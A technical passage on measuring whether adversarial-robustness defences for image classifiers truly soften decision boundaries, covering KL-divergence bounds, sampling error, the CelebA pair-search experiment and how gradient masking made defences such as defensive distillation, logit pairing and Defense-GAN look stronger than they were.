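For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound is 0.02 nats, and for 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.83. In the other direction, KL(P‖Q) is smallest when each of the tied classes has probability (p₁ + p₂)/2. That minimum is again 0.02 for 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.49 for 0.95 and 0.05. Someone who applied the 0.83 threshold to divergences computed in this direction would wrongly conclude that a pair with a KL of 0.6 nats couldn't have flipped.

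The bound also implies that if a two-class pair flips with a KL of 0.08 nats or less, in either direction, the confidence on both pictures is at most 0.70. A flip with a small KL is therefore direct evidence of moderate probabilities on both sides of the boundary. A small KL without a flip is much weaker evidence. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.82 also gives a KL of about 0.08, and the boundary might be some distance away and completely hard.

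Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most √(KL/2), gives a simpler but looser limit. A total variation of t can lower p₁ by at most t and raise p₂ by at most t, so the classification margin, p₁ − p₂, changes by at most 2t, which is at most √(2 KL). The label therefore can't change if the KL is below half the square of the margin. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses this to certify a defence that adds noise to each pixel and then rounds its colour to one of a few values. It calculates the largest KL divergence that an attack of a given size could cause and compares it with half the squared margin.

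Pinsker's lower bound holds for both directions of KL divergence, so it is a safe rough check when a report doesn't state which direction it used. For class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 nats, almost the same as the exact bounds. For 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.41 nats, while the exact bounds for the two directions are 0.49 and 0.83.

### Why a free search can always find flips

However much a defence softens the boundary, it can't remove close pairs with different labels from a generator's range unless the classifier gives every picture in the range the same label. Suppose the generator G turns code a into a picture labelled "male" and code b into one labelled "female". Bisecting between the codes instead of the pictures halves the distance between the codes each round while keeping the pictures' labels different. Because G is continuous, the pictures also get closer, and enough rounds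 bring them within any chosen distance of each other.

*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task itself* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) makes this point about all classifiers with a finite number of labels. The paper states it for compact spaces, but the argument works only if the space is connected, meaning that no gap separates one part from another. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1 together with those from 2 to 3 form a compact set, but a classifier that labels the lower group A and the upper group B has no close pairs with different labels. The set of pictures a generator can produce has no such gap, because a continuous path of codes joins any two of them.

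If the classifier's probabilities are continuous too, they converge as the two pictures get closer. The pair KL of these flips can therefore be arbitrarily small, even at a very steep boundary. At a fixed distance, training can greatly lower the pair KL, but it can't eliminate the flips.

A search that looked only for flips and never failed would therefore have a flip fraction of 100% against any classifier that predicts both classes. Real searches score lower partly because they fail. The overpowered attack may also return a pair that doesn't flip, because it maximises the difference in probabilities. For example, it would choose a pair at 0.60 and 0.95 over one at 0.45 and 0.55. When the flip fraction falls to 22%, as it did for CelebA, flips still exist, but they have become harder to find or less likely to have the largest difference in probabilities. The fraction can reach zero in practice,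 which would be a reason to suspect the search.

Attacks on fixed test images are different because the attacker can't choose where to start. If every test image lies farther from the boundary than the attack can reach, no label changes and the flip fraction is truly zero. Jalal and colleagues saw both situations in one handwritten-digit classifier. After long adversarial training, it resisted their pixel attack on all its training images, but the overpowered attack still found close pairs that it labelled differently.

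Turnbull and Čevora don't regard the existence of such pairs as a problem in itself. In practice, they care that few inputs lie near the boundary and that the classifier is suitably uncertain about those that do. A flip fraction from a free search measures neither, so it should never be the only evidence for softening.

### Means and quantiles

If all 100 pairs in a sample have a pair KL of 0.08, as for flips between 0.6 and 0.4, the boundary is soft everywhere the search covered. If instead 98 pairs have a KL of 0.02 and the other two have a KL of 3.00, which for a symmetric flip means a confidence of about 0.96 on both sides, the mean is still 0.08. But the boundary now has at least two hard places, and either one is enough for an attacker.

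The two samples differ in their quantiles. The median and 99th percentile are both 0.08 in the first sample, but 0.02 and 3.00 in the second. A sensible minimum is to report the mean, median, 90th and 99th percentiles and maximum for each classifier, with a histogram if there is room. The upper quantiles need a large sample, because the 99th percentile of 100 pairs depends on only one or two of them.

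It also helps to report the KL separately for pairs that flip and pairs that don't. A defence that reduces the fraction of flips can lower the overall mean even if the mean within each group stays the same. For example, if flipping pairs have a mean KL of 2 nats and the others 0.1, the overall mean is 1.24 with 60% flips and 0.48 with 20%. The confidence shift needs to be split the same way, since a mean of −0.10 could come from a small fall on every image or a large fall on a few.

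### Sampling error

A flip fraction from a limited number of pairs is only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. For a fraction f out of n pairs, its 95% limits are

(f + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n).

A flip fraction of 22% has an interval of about 15% to 31% with 100 pairs, and 19.5% to 24.7% with 1,000. The formula still works when the search finds no flips, giving an interval from 0% to 3.7% for zero out of 100. For the mean or a quantile of the pair KL, the evaluator can use the bootstrap: draw n pairs at random from the sample with replacement, recompute the figure, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

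These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If an evaluator runs ten searches from each of 100 starting points and all ten end in nearly the same place, the 1,000 pairs provide little more information than 100 would, and the interval for 22% should be close to the wide one. Felicio calculated intervals across models and texts, not across the 802 altered copies, because copies of one model tested on one text have too much in common. For image pairs, the evaluator can similarly resample starting points, keeping all the pairs from each one together. The resulting interval still reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of pairs. To measure how much the result depends on chance in training, the evaluator has to train both classifiers several times.

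Frozen pairs allow a sharper comparison because both classifiers label the same pictures. Suppose 60 of 100 frozen pairs flip before a defence and 48 flip after it. If the two results are treated as separate samples, their intervals overlap, at 50% to 69% and 38% to 58%. But pairs that behave the same way both times don't affect the difference, so the test should use only the pairs that changed. If 14 pairs stopped flipping and 2 started, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time if both changes were equally likely. If 40 stopped and 28 started, the totals would still be 60 and 48, but that probability would be about 18%.

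This is the exact McNemar's test. The pair KL and the total variation can also be compared pair by pair. For each frozen pair, the evaluator subtracts the value before the defence from the value after it, then bootstraps the mean or median of the differences. Fresh pairs aren't matched across the two classifiers, so the evaluator has to treat them as separate samples and will usually need more of them to detect the same change.

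## Reading a before-and-after result: the CelebA experiment

Jalal and colleagues ran their pair search against a CelebA gender classifier, retrained the classifier on pairs of the same kind, and searched again. They reported a flip fraction and a mean pair KL before and after retraining. Little can be concluded from either figure alone, because a boundary can move without softening, and a mean can hide places where the boundary is still hard. Together, the figures limit how much the retrained classifier's probabilities can change, on average, where its label changes.

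### The design

The classifier labels a face "male" or "female". The generator was a BEGAN, a type of GAN. The first search ran for 10,000 rounds against the undefended classifier.

Jalal and colleagues retrained the classifier with a second loss added to the usual one on labelled photographs. At every training step, they ran a 500-round version of the search against the current classifier and penalised the squared difference between its outputs on the two faces in each resulting pair. (Their formula squares the difference, but they describe the procedure using only the ℓ2 distance, which is normally not squared.) The penalty needs no labels for the generated faces.

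They then tested the defended classifier on the frozen pairs and on fresh pairs from another 10,000-round search.

| | Undefended classifier | Defended, fresh pairs | Defended, frozen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that are valid | 93% | 100% | same valid pairs as undefended |
| Valid pairs that flip | 57% | 22% | 18% |
| Mean pair KL | 2.47 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

Both classifiers were 97% accurate on ordinary photographs without the projection step, so the defence lowered the pair KL without causing more mistakes on those photographs. But accuracy depends only on labels, and Jalal and colleagues don't report the classifiers' confidence on those photographs.

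The missing details probably matter little. The search treats the two pictures of a pair alike, so over many pairs the two directions of the KL divergence should have nearly the same mean. If the logarithms were base 2, all three KLs would shrink by the same factor. The number of pairs is unknown, but even with 50 pairs per classifier, the 95% intervals would be roughly 43% to 70% for the undefended classifier's flip fraction and 13% to 35% for the defended one's. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of pairs, unless many searches ended in the same place. In a sample that small, the difference between 18% and 22% could easily be due to chance.

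The change in the valid share can't explain the drop either. If we count every search, valid or not, the undefended classifier's flip fraction would be 53% if none of the invalid pairs flipped and 60% if all of them did, both far above 22%.

### Combining the flip fraction and the KL

The useful quantity is the mean KL of the flipped pairs alone, because those pairs certainly have the boundary between them. Jalal and colleagues don't report it, but an upper limit follows from the figures they do report. For the fresh pairs, the calculation has three steps:

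1. KL divergence is never negative, so the flipped pairs contribute at most the whole of the mean, 0.08. They make up 22% of the pairs, so their own mean KL is at most 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36 nats.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the change in the probability of "male" between the two pictures of a pair, which is their total variation, is at most √(KL/2).
3. The mean of several square roots is never more than the square root of their mean. The mean change in probability is therefore at most √(0.36/2) = 0.43.

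The third step applies Jensen's inequality. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training language models from human feedback, uses it the same way to turn an average KL into a bound on average total variation.

A change of 0.43 could take the probability of "male" from 0.71 to 0.29, or from 0.90 to 0.47. In either case, the average confidence on the two pictures is about 0.71. In any two-class flip, the change in probability determines the average confidence. If the probability of "male" is a on one picture and b on the other, with a above 0.5 and b below it, the two confidences are a and 1 − b, and their average is 0.5 + (a − b)/2. A limit on the change in probability therefore also limits the average confidence.

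| Flipped pairs only | Mean KL, at most | Mean change in probability, at most | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 4.33 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Defended, fresh pairs | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Defended, frozen pairs | 0.039 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The first row needs a different inequality. At 4.33 nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by 1.47, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for divergences of 2 nats or more. It bounds total variation by √(1 − e^(−KL)), but that is 0.99 here, which still rules out almost nothing.

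A high mean KL doesn't prove that most pairs changed sharply. Suppose 6 pairs out of 100 had a KL of 40 nats, 51 flipped between 0.55 and 0.45, and the other 43 had identical outputs. The flip fraction would be 57% and the mean KL about 2.4, although nearly all the pairs were soft. The best evidence that the real pairs weren't like this is a set of randomly chosen successful pairs that Jalal and colleagues printed for the undefended classifier, whose confidence they describe as changing drastically. A few extreme pairs might still account for much of the thirtyfold fall in mean KL, so it is a poor headline figure. The limit of 0.43 doesn't depend on the undefended classifier.

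The calculation assumes natural logarithms and a mean over all valid pairs, whether they flip or not. If the published 0.08 is in bits, the limit falls from 0.43 to about 0.36. Rounding in the published figures could raise the 0.43 to 0.44. For the frozen pairs, the calculation also assumes that the "average classification divergence" of 0.007 is the same KL as in the other results.

The true values may be well below these limits. If flipped and unflipped fresh pairs had the same mean KL, the flipped pairs would average 0.08 nats, and their mean change in probability would be at most 0.20. Pinsker's inequality is also somewhat loose. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out that inverting the two-outcome KL numerically gives a tighter limit. For a symmetric flip with a KL of 0.36 nats, this gives a change of 0.41 instead of 0.43.

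All of these limits are on means, so the boundary could still be hard in some places. As many as 2.7% of the fresh pairs, or about one flipped pair in eight, could have a KL of 3 nats. A list of the individual KLs would show whether any did.

### Whether the boundary moved or softened

The figures are evidence of both. Of every 100 frozen pairs, 57 flipped on the undefended classifier and 18 on the defended one, so at least 39 stopped flipping. The two pictures in each of those pairs are now on the same side of the boundary, so the boundary must have moved. Temperature scaling couldn't have moved it, because it doesn't change any predicted labels.

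But the drop in KL is too large for movement alone to explain. If the defence had only lowered the flip fraction from 57% to 22%, the mean KL among flipped pairs and among unflipped pairs would have stayed the same. If all of the original mean of 2.47 nats came from flipped pairs, those pairs averaged 2.47 / 0.57 = 4.33 nats, and the new overall mean would be 0.22 × 4.33 = 0.95. If some of it came from unflipped pairs, the new mean would be higher, because their share of the sample grew. The observed mean is 0.08, less than a tenth of the lowest value that fewer flips alone could produce, so the outputs must have become more alike within at least one of the two groups.

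The flipped pairs show that this happened at the boundary too. If the boundary had moved but stayed as hard as before, pairs that straddled it would still have large changes in probability. The mean change on the fresh pairs that straddle the new boundary is at most 0.43.

This argument has a gap. The validity rule sets a maximum distance but no minimum, and Jalal and colleagues don't report how far apart the fresh pairs ended. If the flipped ones ended very close together, even a steep boundary would give them similar probabilities, a problem the frozen pairs don't have. The flipped pairs probably didn't end that close, since the search usually gains by using the full distance allowed, but the final distances would show whether they did.

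### Why the frozen pairs look so much softer

The mean KL on the frozen pairs is about a tenth of that on the fresh pairs, although the flip fractions are close. Selection is probably one cause, because the first search had 10,000 rounds to find the pictures, and the small differences between them, that the undefended classifier was most sensitive to. A different classifier will usually be less sensitive to those differences, whether or not it has a soft boundary. For example, it may react strongly to a change around the eyes, when most of the frozen pairs differ in facial hair.

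Some of the fall from 2.47 to 0.007 might therefore have occurred without the defence. An evaluator can measure how much by training a second undefended classifier from a different random starting point and running the frozen pairs through it. If the second classifier's mean KL on those pairs were 1.5, for example, only the fall from 1.5 to 0.007 would be evidence for the defence. Jalal and colleagues report no such control.

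Fresh pairs don't need it, because each search targets the weaknesses of the classifier it attacks. So 0.08 is the fairer figure for the defended classifier, and 0.43 is the fairer limit on its change in probability.

### How close the measure is to the training target

The pair KL is not an independent test of this defence, because training reduced almost the same quantity. If the probability of "male" changes by t between two pictures, the probability of "female" changes by t the other way, so the training penalty, the squared difference between the two outputs, is 2t². By Pinsker's inequality, the KL is at least 2t², and for moderate probabilities it is barely more. On a flip between 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.080 and the KL is 0.081. The KL can be far larger than the penalty only when the outputs are extreme.

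The low fresh KL shows that the training worked on pairs it hadn't used, under a search twenty times as long, but not that the softening extends beyond what the training targeted. Every pair came from one generator, and Jalal and colleagues found in their work on handwritten digits that training on too many generated pairs can make a classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts. The CelebA classifier might have learned to give similar outputs on BEGAN's faces while its outputs still change abruptly between real photographs. Pairs from a second generator, or pairs made by altering test photographs, would test this.

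### Confidence on the borderline faces

Jalal and colleagues show the confidence shift in a figure but don't report an average. The figure contains a random selection of the frozen pictures, with the undefended classifier's probabilities in blue and the defended classifier's in green. According to the caption, the defence makes the classifier "reduce its confidence on such borderline images".

For the frozen pairs that still flip, the flip fraction and the KL already imply low confidence, at most 0.57 on average. The figure's examples matter more for the 82% that don't flip. Those pairs have a mean KL of at most 0.009 nats, which would fit a defended classifier that gave both pictures 0.55 "male" or one that gave both 0.99. The first classifier would be uncertain about these faces, while the second would have moved its boundary away from them. The mean confidence over all the frozen pictures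 would show how common each case is, but a handful of examples can't.

The confidence figure has the same selection problem as the frozen KL, so the second undefended classifier would be a useful control here too. Measuring the confidence shift on ordinary photographs would also help check that the softening is local to the boundary.

### Accuracy with the projection step

Jalal and colleagues also measured accuracy with the projection step in place, so that the classifier received the generator's nearest match to each input. The table gives their results on unaltered photographs, under the overpowered attack, and under PGD and its one-step relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), both at a strength of 0.1.

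| Accuracy with projection | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 84% | 90% |
| Overpowered attack | 0% | 90% |
| PGD, strength 0.1 | 62% | 75% |
| FGSM, strength 0.1 | 80% | 77% |

The rise from 0% to 90% is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Jalal and colleagues report that, after the actual projection step, both pictures in every pair from the first search got the same label. They attribute this to imperfections in the projection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found something similar with an earlier projection defence on handwritten digits in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A perfect projection would leave a picture in the generator's range unchanged, but the real one uses gradient descent to look for the nearest match and returns a slightly different picture. The 0% therefore probably comes from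 running the classifier directly on the generated pictures, as if the projection were perfect.

Even so, it is unclear what the percentage counts. Two faces this close together should normally have the same true class, so each flipped pair has one correct label and one wrong one. With 57% of pairs flipping, at least 28% of the labels would be correct before retraining, not 0%. If a pair counts as correct only when both labels are correct, accuracy after retraining could be at most 78% on the fresh pairs, because 22% of them flip, and at most 82% on the frozen pairs. Both limits are below 90%. The 0% and 90% accuracies must therefore come from another way of counting or another run of the attack, so an evaluator shouldn't treat them as a restatement of the flip fractions.

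The other two attacks start from real photographs with known labels, and their results are mixed. Retraining raised accuracy on unaltered photographs by 6 points, perhaps because a classifier that is less sensitive to small differences between generated faces handles an inexact match better. Some of the gain under PGD may have the same cause. PGD lowered accuracy by 22 points relative to unaltered photographs before retraining and by 15 after. FGSM lowered it by 4 points before and 13 after. So although retraining sharply reduced the pair KL, it made the system more sensitive to FGSM and less sensitive to PGD.

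Athalye and colleagues advise evaluators to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. The CelebA percentages allow only a range for that figure. For PGD and FGSM together, it is 42% to 62% before retraining and 52% to 75% after. The upper ends are more likely, because an image misclassified under FGSM's single step will usually be misclassified under PGD's many steps too. That would make the retrained system better by up to 13 points. Both ranges may still be too high. As Jalal and colleagues acknowledge, PGD and FGSM can't compute gradients through the projection step, and an attack that gets around this could lower the accuracy of either system.

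## When outputs soften but the defence has not improved

The flip fraction, the pair KL and the confidence on borderline images can all fall while the classifier remains just as easy to fool. The classifier may have become less confident about every image, or the search for close pairs may have missed the places where the output still changes sharply. Several well-known defences looked strong for one of these reasons until someone attacked them in a different way.

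### Lower confidence on every image

Suppose an undefended classifier gives "male" a probability of 0.94 on one picture in a close pair and 0.06 on the other. Dividing all its logits by a temperature of 6.8 changes these to 0.60 and 0.40. The pair KL drops from 2.42 nats to 0.08, almost the same fall as in the CelebA experiment. But every label stays the same, so every adversarial example that worked before still works.

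The change can be detected on ordinary photographs. The classifier's confidence on one of them falls from 0.999 to 0.73, which is far too low for a classifier that labels 97% of such photographs correctly. A defence that softened only the boundary would leave that confidence almost unchanged.

To remove the effect, an evaluator can fit a temperature to each classifier before comparing them:

1. Set aside labelled photographs that neither classifier saw in training.
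2. For each classifier, find the temperature that gives the lowest average of −ln(probability of the correct class) on those photographs.
3. Divide the classifier's logits by that temperature, then recompute its probabilities and pair KL on the close pairs.

The photographs should be ordinary ones, because a temperature fitted on borderline pairs could cancel the local softening that the evaluator wants to measure.

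The table shows how this works for three classifiers that each label 97% of photographs correctly. For simplicity, each classifier's confidence is the same on every photograph, so the best temperature is the one that brings that confidence to 0.97.

| Classifier | Confidence on photographs | Probability of "male" on the pair | Pair KL before fitting | Fitted temperature | Pair KL after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
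| Original | 0.999 | 0.94, 0.06 | 2.42 | 1.99 | 0.83 |
| All logits divided by 6.8 | 0.73 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Softer only near the boundary | 0.999 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.02 |

Fitting the temperature makes the rescaled classifier identical to the original, while the locally softened one keeps its advantage. Jalal and colleagues do not report this comparison for CelebA. Their defence changed labels, which changing the temperature alone cannot do, but a general loss of confidence could still explain part of the fall in pair KL.

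A fitted temperature corrects only a uniform change of scale. Suppose a defence averages each of the original classifier's outputs with 0.5. The pair then gets 0.72 and 0.28, with a KL of 0.42, and the photographs get 0.75. Fitting raises the pair KL to 2.71, so the classifier looks harder than the original even though it assigns the same labels. It is therefore best to report the figures both before and after fitting.

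### When temperature also weakens the attack

An extreme temperature can make a classifier look robust as well as soft. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They changed only the temperature of a trained classifier, which left its accuracy on unaltered reviews at 88.96%. Lowering the temperature until the average confidence was 99.98% raised accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, from 17.82% to 54.35%. Raising the temperature until the average confidence was barely above 50% had a smaller effect, increasing accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, from 20.11% to 32.18%.

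No label had changed in either case, so the adversarial reviews still existed, but the attacks had stopped finding them. These attacks look for small alterations that lower the probability of the correct class. When nearly all inputs get a probability of 1, or nearly all get 0.5, most alterations barely change that probability.

Raina and colleagues countered this by attacking a copy of the classifier with a fitted temperature, then testing the original on the resulting reviews. For the overconfident classifier, accuracy under TextFooler went back to 17.82%. For the underconfident one, fitting the temperature hardly helped, and accuracy under DeepWordBug stayed at 31.52%. They had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best, which brought accuracy down to 21.98%.

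They suggest that the temperature was hard to fit because the right value lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1. A softened classifier may also need a temperature in that range. Searching over the logarithm of the temperature covers values below 1 as thoroughly as those above it. The evaluator should also check that average confidence on the photographs is close to accuracy after fitting. The evaluator can then run the pair search on the fitted copies of both classifiers, so that a difference in scale doesn't make one search weaker than the other.

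### Label smoothing

Normal training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, while label smoothing uses less extreme targets. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested a heavy version on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a target of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by ln(0.19/0.09), or 0.75, so training no longer hardens the boundary by making the logits grow without limit. The network's logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 after normal training.

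The table compares its accuracy with that of an adversarially trained network. Every attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
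| Output Diversified Initialization, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Under PGD, label smoothing seemed to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, but restarts reversed the result. MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class on each restart, and Output Diversified Initialization picks starting points that produce varied logits. The PGD results were already suspect because accuracy rose by almost 11 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 20 smaller ones, and a longer search should lower accuracy at least as much as a shorter one.

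### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a network on soft labels, but it hardened the network's outputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second at the same temperature. The second network classified new images at a temperature of 1. On one of their networks, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. They attributed the gain to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients that attackers use.

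Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defence for handwritten digits with a temperature of 100. The distilled network learned much larger logits to compensate for the division by 100 in training. Their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an undistilled network. Without the division, these logits made the network extremely confident. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.0066 at a logit difference of 5, but about 10⁻²¹⁷ at 500, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

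The standard attack succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100, as in training, before computing gradients, made two small changes to how the attack chose pixels, and succeeded on 96.4%. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up to the original defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade it.

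A pair search against such a network would get almost no gradient, so it would return few flips and a low pair KL even though the boundary had become harder. Confidence on ordinary photographs would be close to 1, whereas softening should lower it. Any frozen pairs still on opposite sides of the boundary would have a very large KL.

### Logit pairing

The closest precedent for the CelebA defence is adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises differences between a network's outputs on two similar images. It adds the squared difference between the logits for a photograph and an adversarial version of it to the training loss. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) explains that this penalty also affects the overall size of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 cuts the penalty to a hundredth without changing any predicted label, and has the same effect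 as a temperature of 10. The rest of the training loss limits this shrinkage but may not prevent it entirely.

The developers of adversarial logit pairing reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released model and measured 0.6%. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially, and their final attack used up to 1,000 steps. The developers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.

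*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also covers two variants that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits as the attack gets stronger.

| PGD attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
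|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small steps | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 large steps | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

Plots of the loss around test images showed many local peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. Restarts help because some of them begin at points where the search can get past those peaks.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better in these tests. Even without the usual adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy on digits under the strongest attack. But on a small version of ImageNet, accuracy for one of the released models fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Penalising differences between paired outputs may therefore add some real robustness, but how much those differences shrink is a poor measure of how much robustness is gained.

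### How a failed search imitates a soft boundary

All these defences interfered with attacks that follow gradients, an effect called gradient masking. In attacks on fixed test images, masking leaves too many labels unchanged. In a pair search, it lowers both the flip fraction and the pair KL. When the classifier's outputs give no useful gradient, only the distance penalty guides the search. The penalty brings the two pictures within the limit, but nothing moves them towards the boundary, so the search usually ends with a valid pair whose outputs are nearly identical.

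If masking cut the number of flips from 60 in 100 pairs to 20, the mean pair KL could therefore fall by about two-thirds without any change in the boundary. The mean KL of the flipped pairs alone would stay the same, which is another reason to report those pairs separately.

Complete masking is unlikely in the CelebA experiment, because even the flipped fresh pairs can have changed only moderately on average. The search could still have missed harder parts of the boundary. The share of valid pairs rose after the defence, which would fit a weaker pull from the classifier, but either softer outputs or masked gradients could weaken that pull.

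The measured accuracy also depends on which quantity the attack maximises. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) compared 20-step attacks that differed only in that quantity. An attack maximising the KL divergence left a normally trained network with 47.51% accuracy, while one maximising a very slightly smoothed version of the usual training loss left it with 25.3%. They point out that the KL attack's strength depends on the network's own predictions, which the attacker can't control. A defence that changes the network's confidence would therefore also change the strength of this attack between the before and after measurements.

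A safer target for a two-class search uses the logits. The evaluator can measure how far the "male" logit exceeds the "female" logit on one picture, and how far "female" exceeds "male" on the other, then maximise the smaller of the two margins. The smaller margin is positive only when the classifier labels the first picture "male" and the second "female", and its gradient remains useful when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

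### Defense-GAN

The measured accuracy of Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence for handwritten digits, depended heavily on the attack. Like the projection step in the CelebA system, it uses gradient descent to find the nearest picture that a GAN can produce, then classifies that picture. Its developers claimed 96% accuracy under attack. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced accuracy to 55%, and one by Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3%.

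The attack that reached 55% ran the projection step normally to get the classifier's output, but computed gradients as if the projection left the image unchanged.

Jalal and colleagues instead searched the GAN's latent codes for a misclassified picture within the allowed distance of a given test digit. Because the projection was inexact, they averaged the attack's objective over 100 noisy copies at each step, which favoured pictures whose neighbours were also misclassified. This attack produced the 3% accuracy when the projection ran for 20,000 gradient steps. With the 200 steps that Defense-GAN's developers had used, accuracy was 5% after the attack tried several noise levels for each image.

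Defense-GAN's 96% therefore reflected the weakness of the first attack. The same could happen with a pair KL, because it also comes from a search that may stop too early.

### The handwritten-digit result

Jalal and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits by alternating their pair search with ordinary adversarial training. They attacked the test images with 40-step PGD, measuring the attack budget as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

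| Training method | Accuracy, budget 1.5 | Accuracy, budget 2.5 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% | 13.8 |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% | 22.3 |
| Jalal and colleagues | 96.26% | 95.21% | 1.1 |

All three methods trained their classifiers against an attack budget of 1.5. Raising the budget by two-thirds made the other classifiers get many more digits wrong but hardly affected the new one. Either the new training moved the boundary much farther from nearly all the test digits, or PGD was missing adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that one sign of gradient masking is that a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

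Running PGD for 100 steps made almost no difference, giving 95.16% at the larger budget. This is weak reassurance, because a 100-step attack from a poor starting point can get stuck in the same place as a 40-step one. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared attacks on several digit classifiers with the same kind of budget. Even with many restarts, PGD left accuracy an average of 10 points above the lowest that any attack achieved, and 50 points above it in the worst case. In similar tests, *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) found that the protection from adversarial training kept shrinking as attacks ran for longer.

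None of this shows that the 95.21% is wrong, and it is unclear whether anyone has re-tested that classifier. *BreakDat*, a 2018 student project by Prakash, Fernandes and Lau, predates the 2019 classifier and attacked an earlier version of the defence, which put the projection step in front of an ordinary digit classifier. The project estimated gradients numerically. Its multi-step attack caused errors on 36% of 25 images, and the one-step FGSM caused errors on 19% to 25% of 150 images. But changing a single random pixel also led to 18.5% errors, so many of those mistakes probably came from the projection and not from the attack.

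Jalal and colleagues released the trained classifier, so a re-test should be possible. It would need to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy approaches zero and use thousands of restarts. An evaluator can also put an upper limit on the distance to the boundary without using gradients. For each test digit, they can find the nearest image that the classifier puts in a different class, then bisect between the two to find a point where the predicted class changes. The boundary can't be farther from the digit than that point. If many of these points lie within 2.5 of digits that survived PGD, the reported accuracy is too high.

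### Testing the search itself

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes signs of masking for attacks on fixed images. With small changes, these signs also apply to pairs.

| Check | Result that points to a failed search |
|---|---|
| Raise the distance limit in stages | Flip fraction and pair KL hardly rise |
| Set the limit so high that it allows any two pictures | Some searches still end without a flip |
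| Take one large step instead of many small ones | The single step finds larger changes in output |
| Sample many codes at random around each starting point | Sampling finds flips that the gradient search missed |
| Run a search that uses only the classifier's outputs | It finds flips or larger changes that the gradient search missed |

The second check is easy to interpret, because a search that can choose any two pictures should always find one clearly of a man and one clearly of a woman. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) reports the equivalent test for fixed images, raising the attack budget until the attack fooled the classifier on every image.

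Both classifiers in a comparison must get the same number of restarts, because running ten searches from each starting point and keeping the best pair raises the flip fraction for any classifier. If a single search finds a flip 20% of the time, ten independent searches will find at least one 89% of the time. The evaluator should also plot the results against the number of restarts. If they are still rising at the end, the search hasn't run for long enough.

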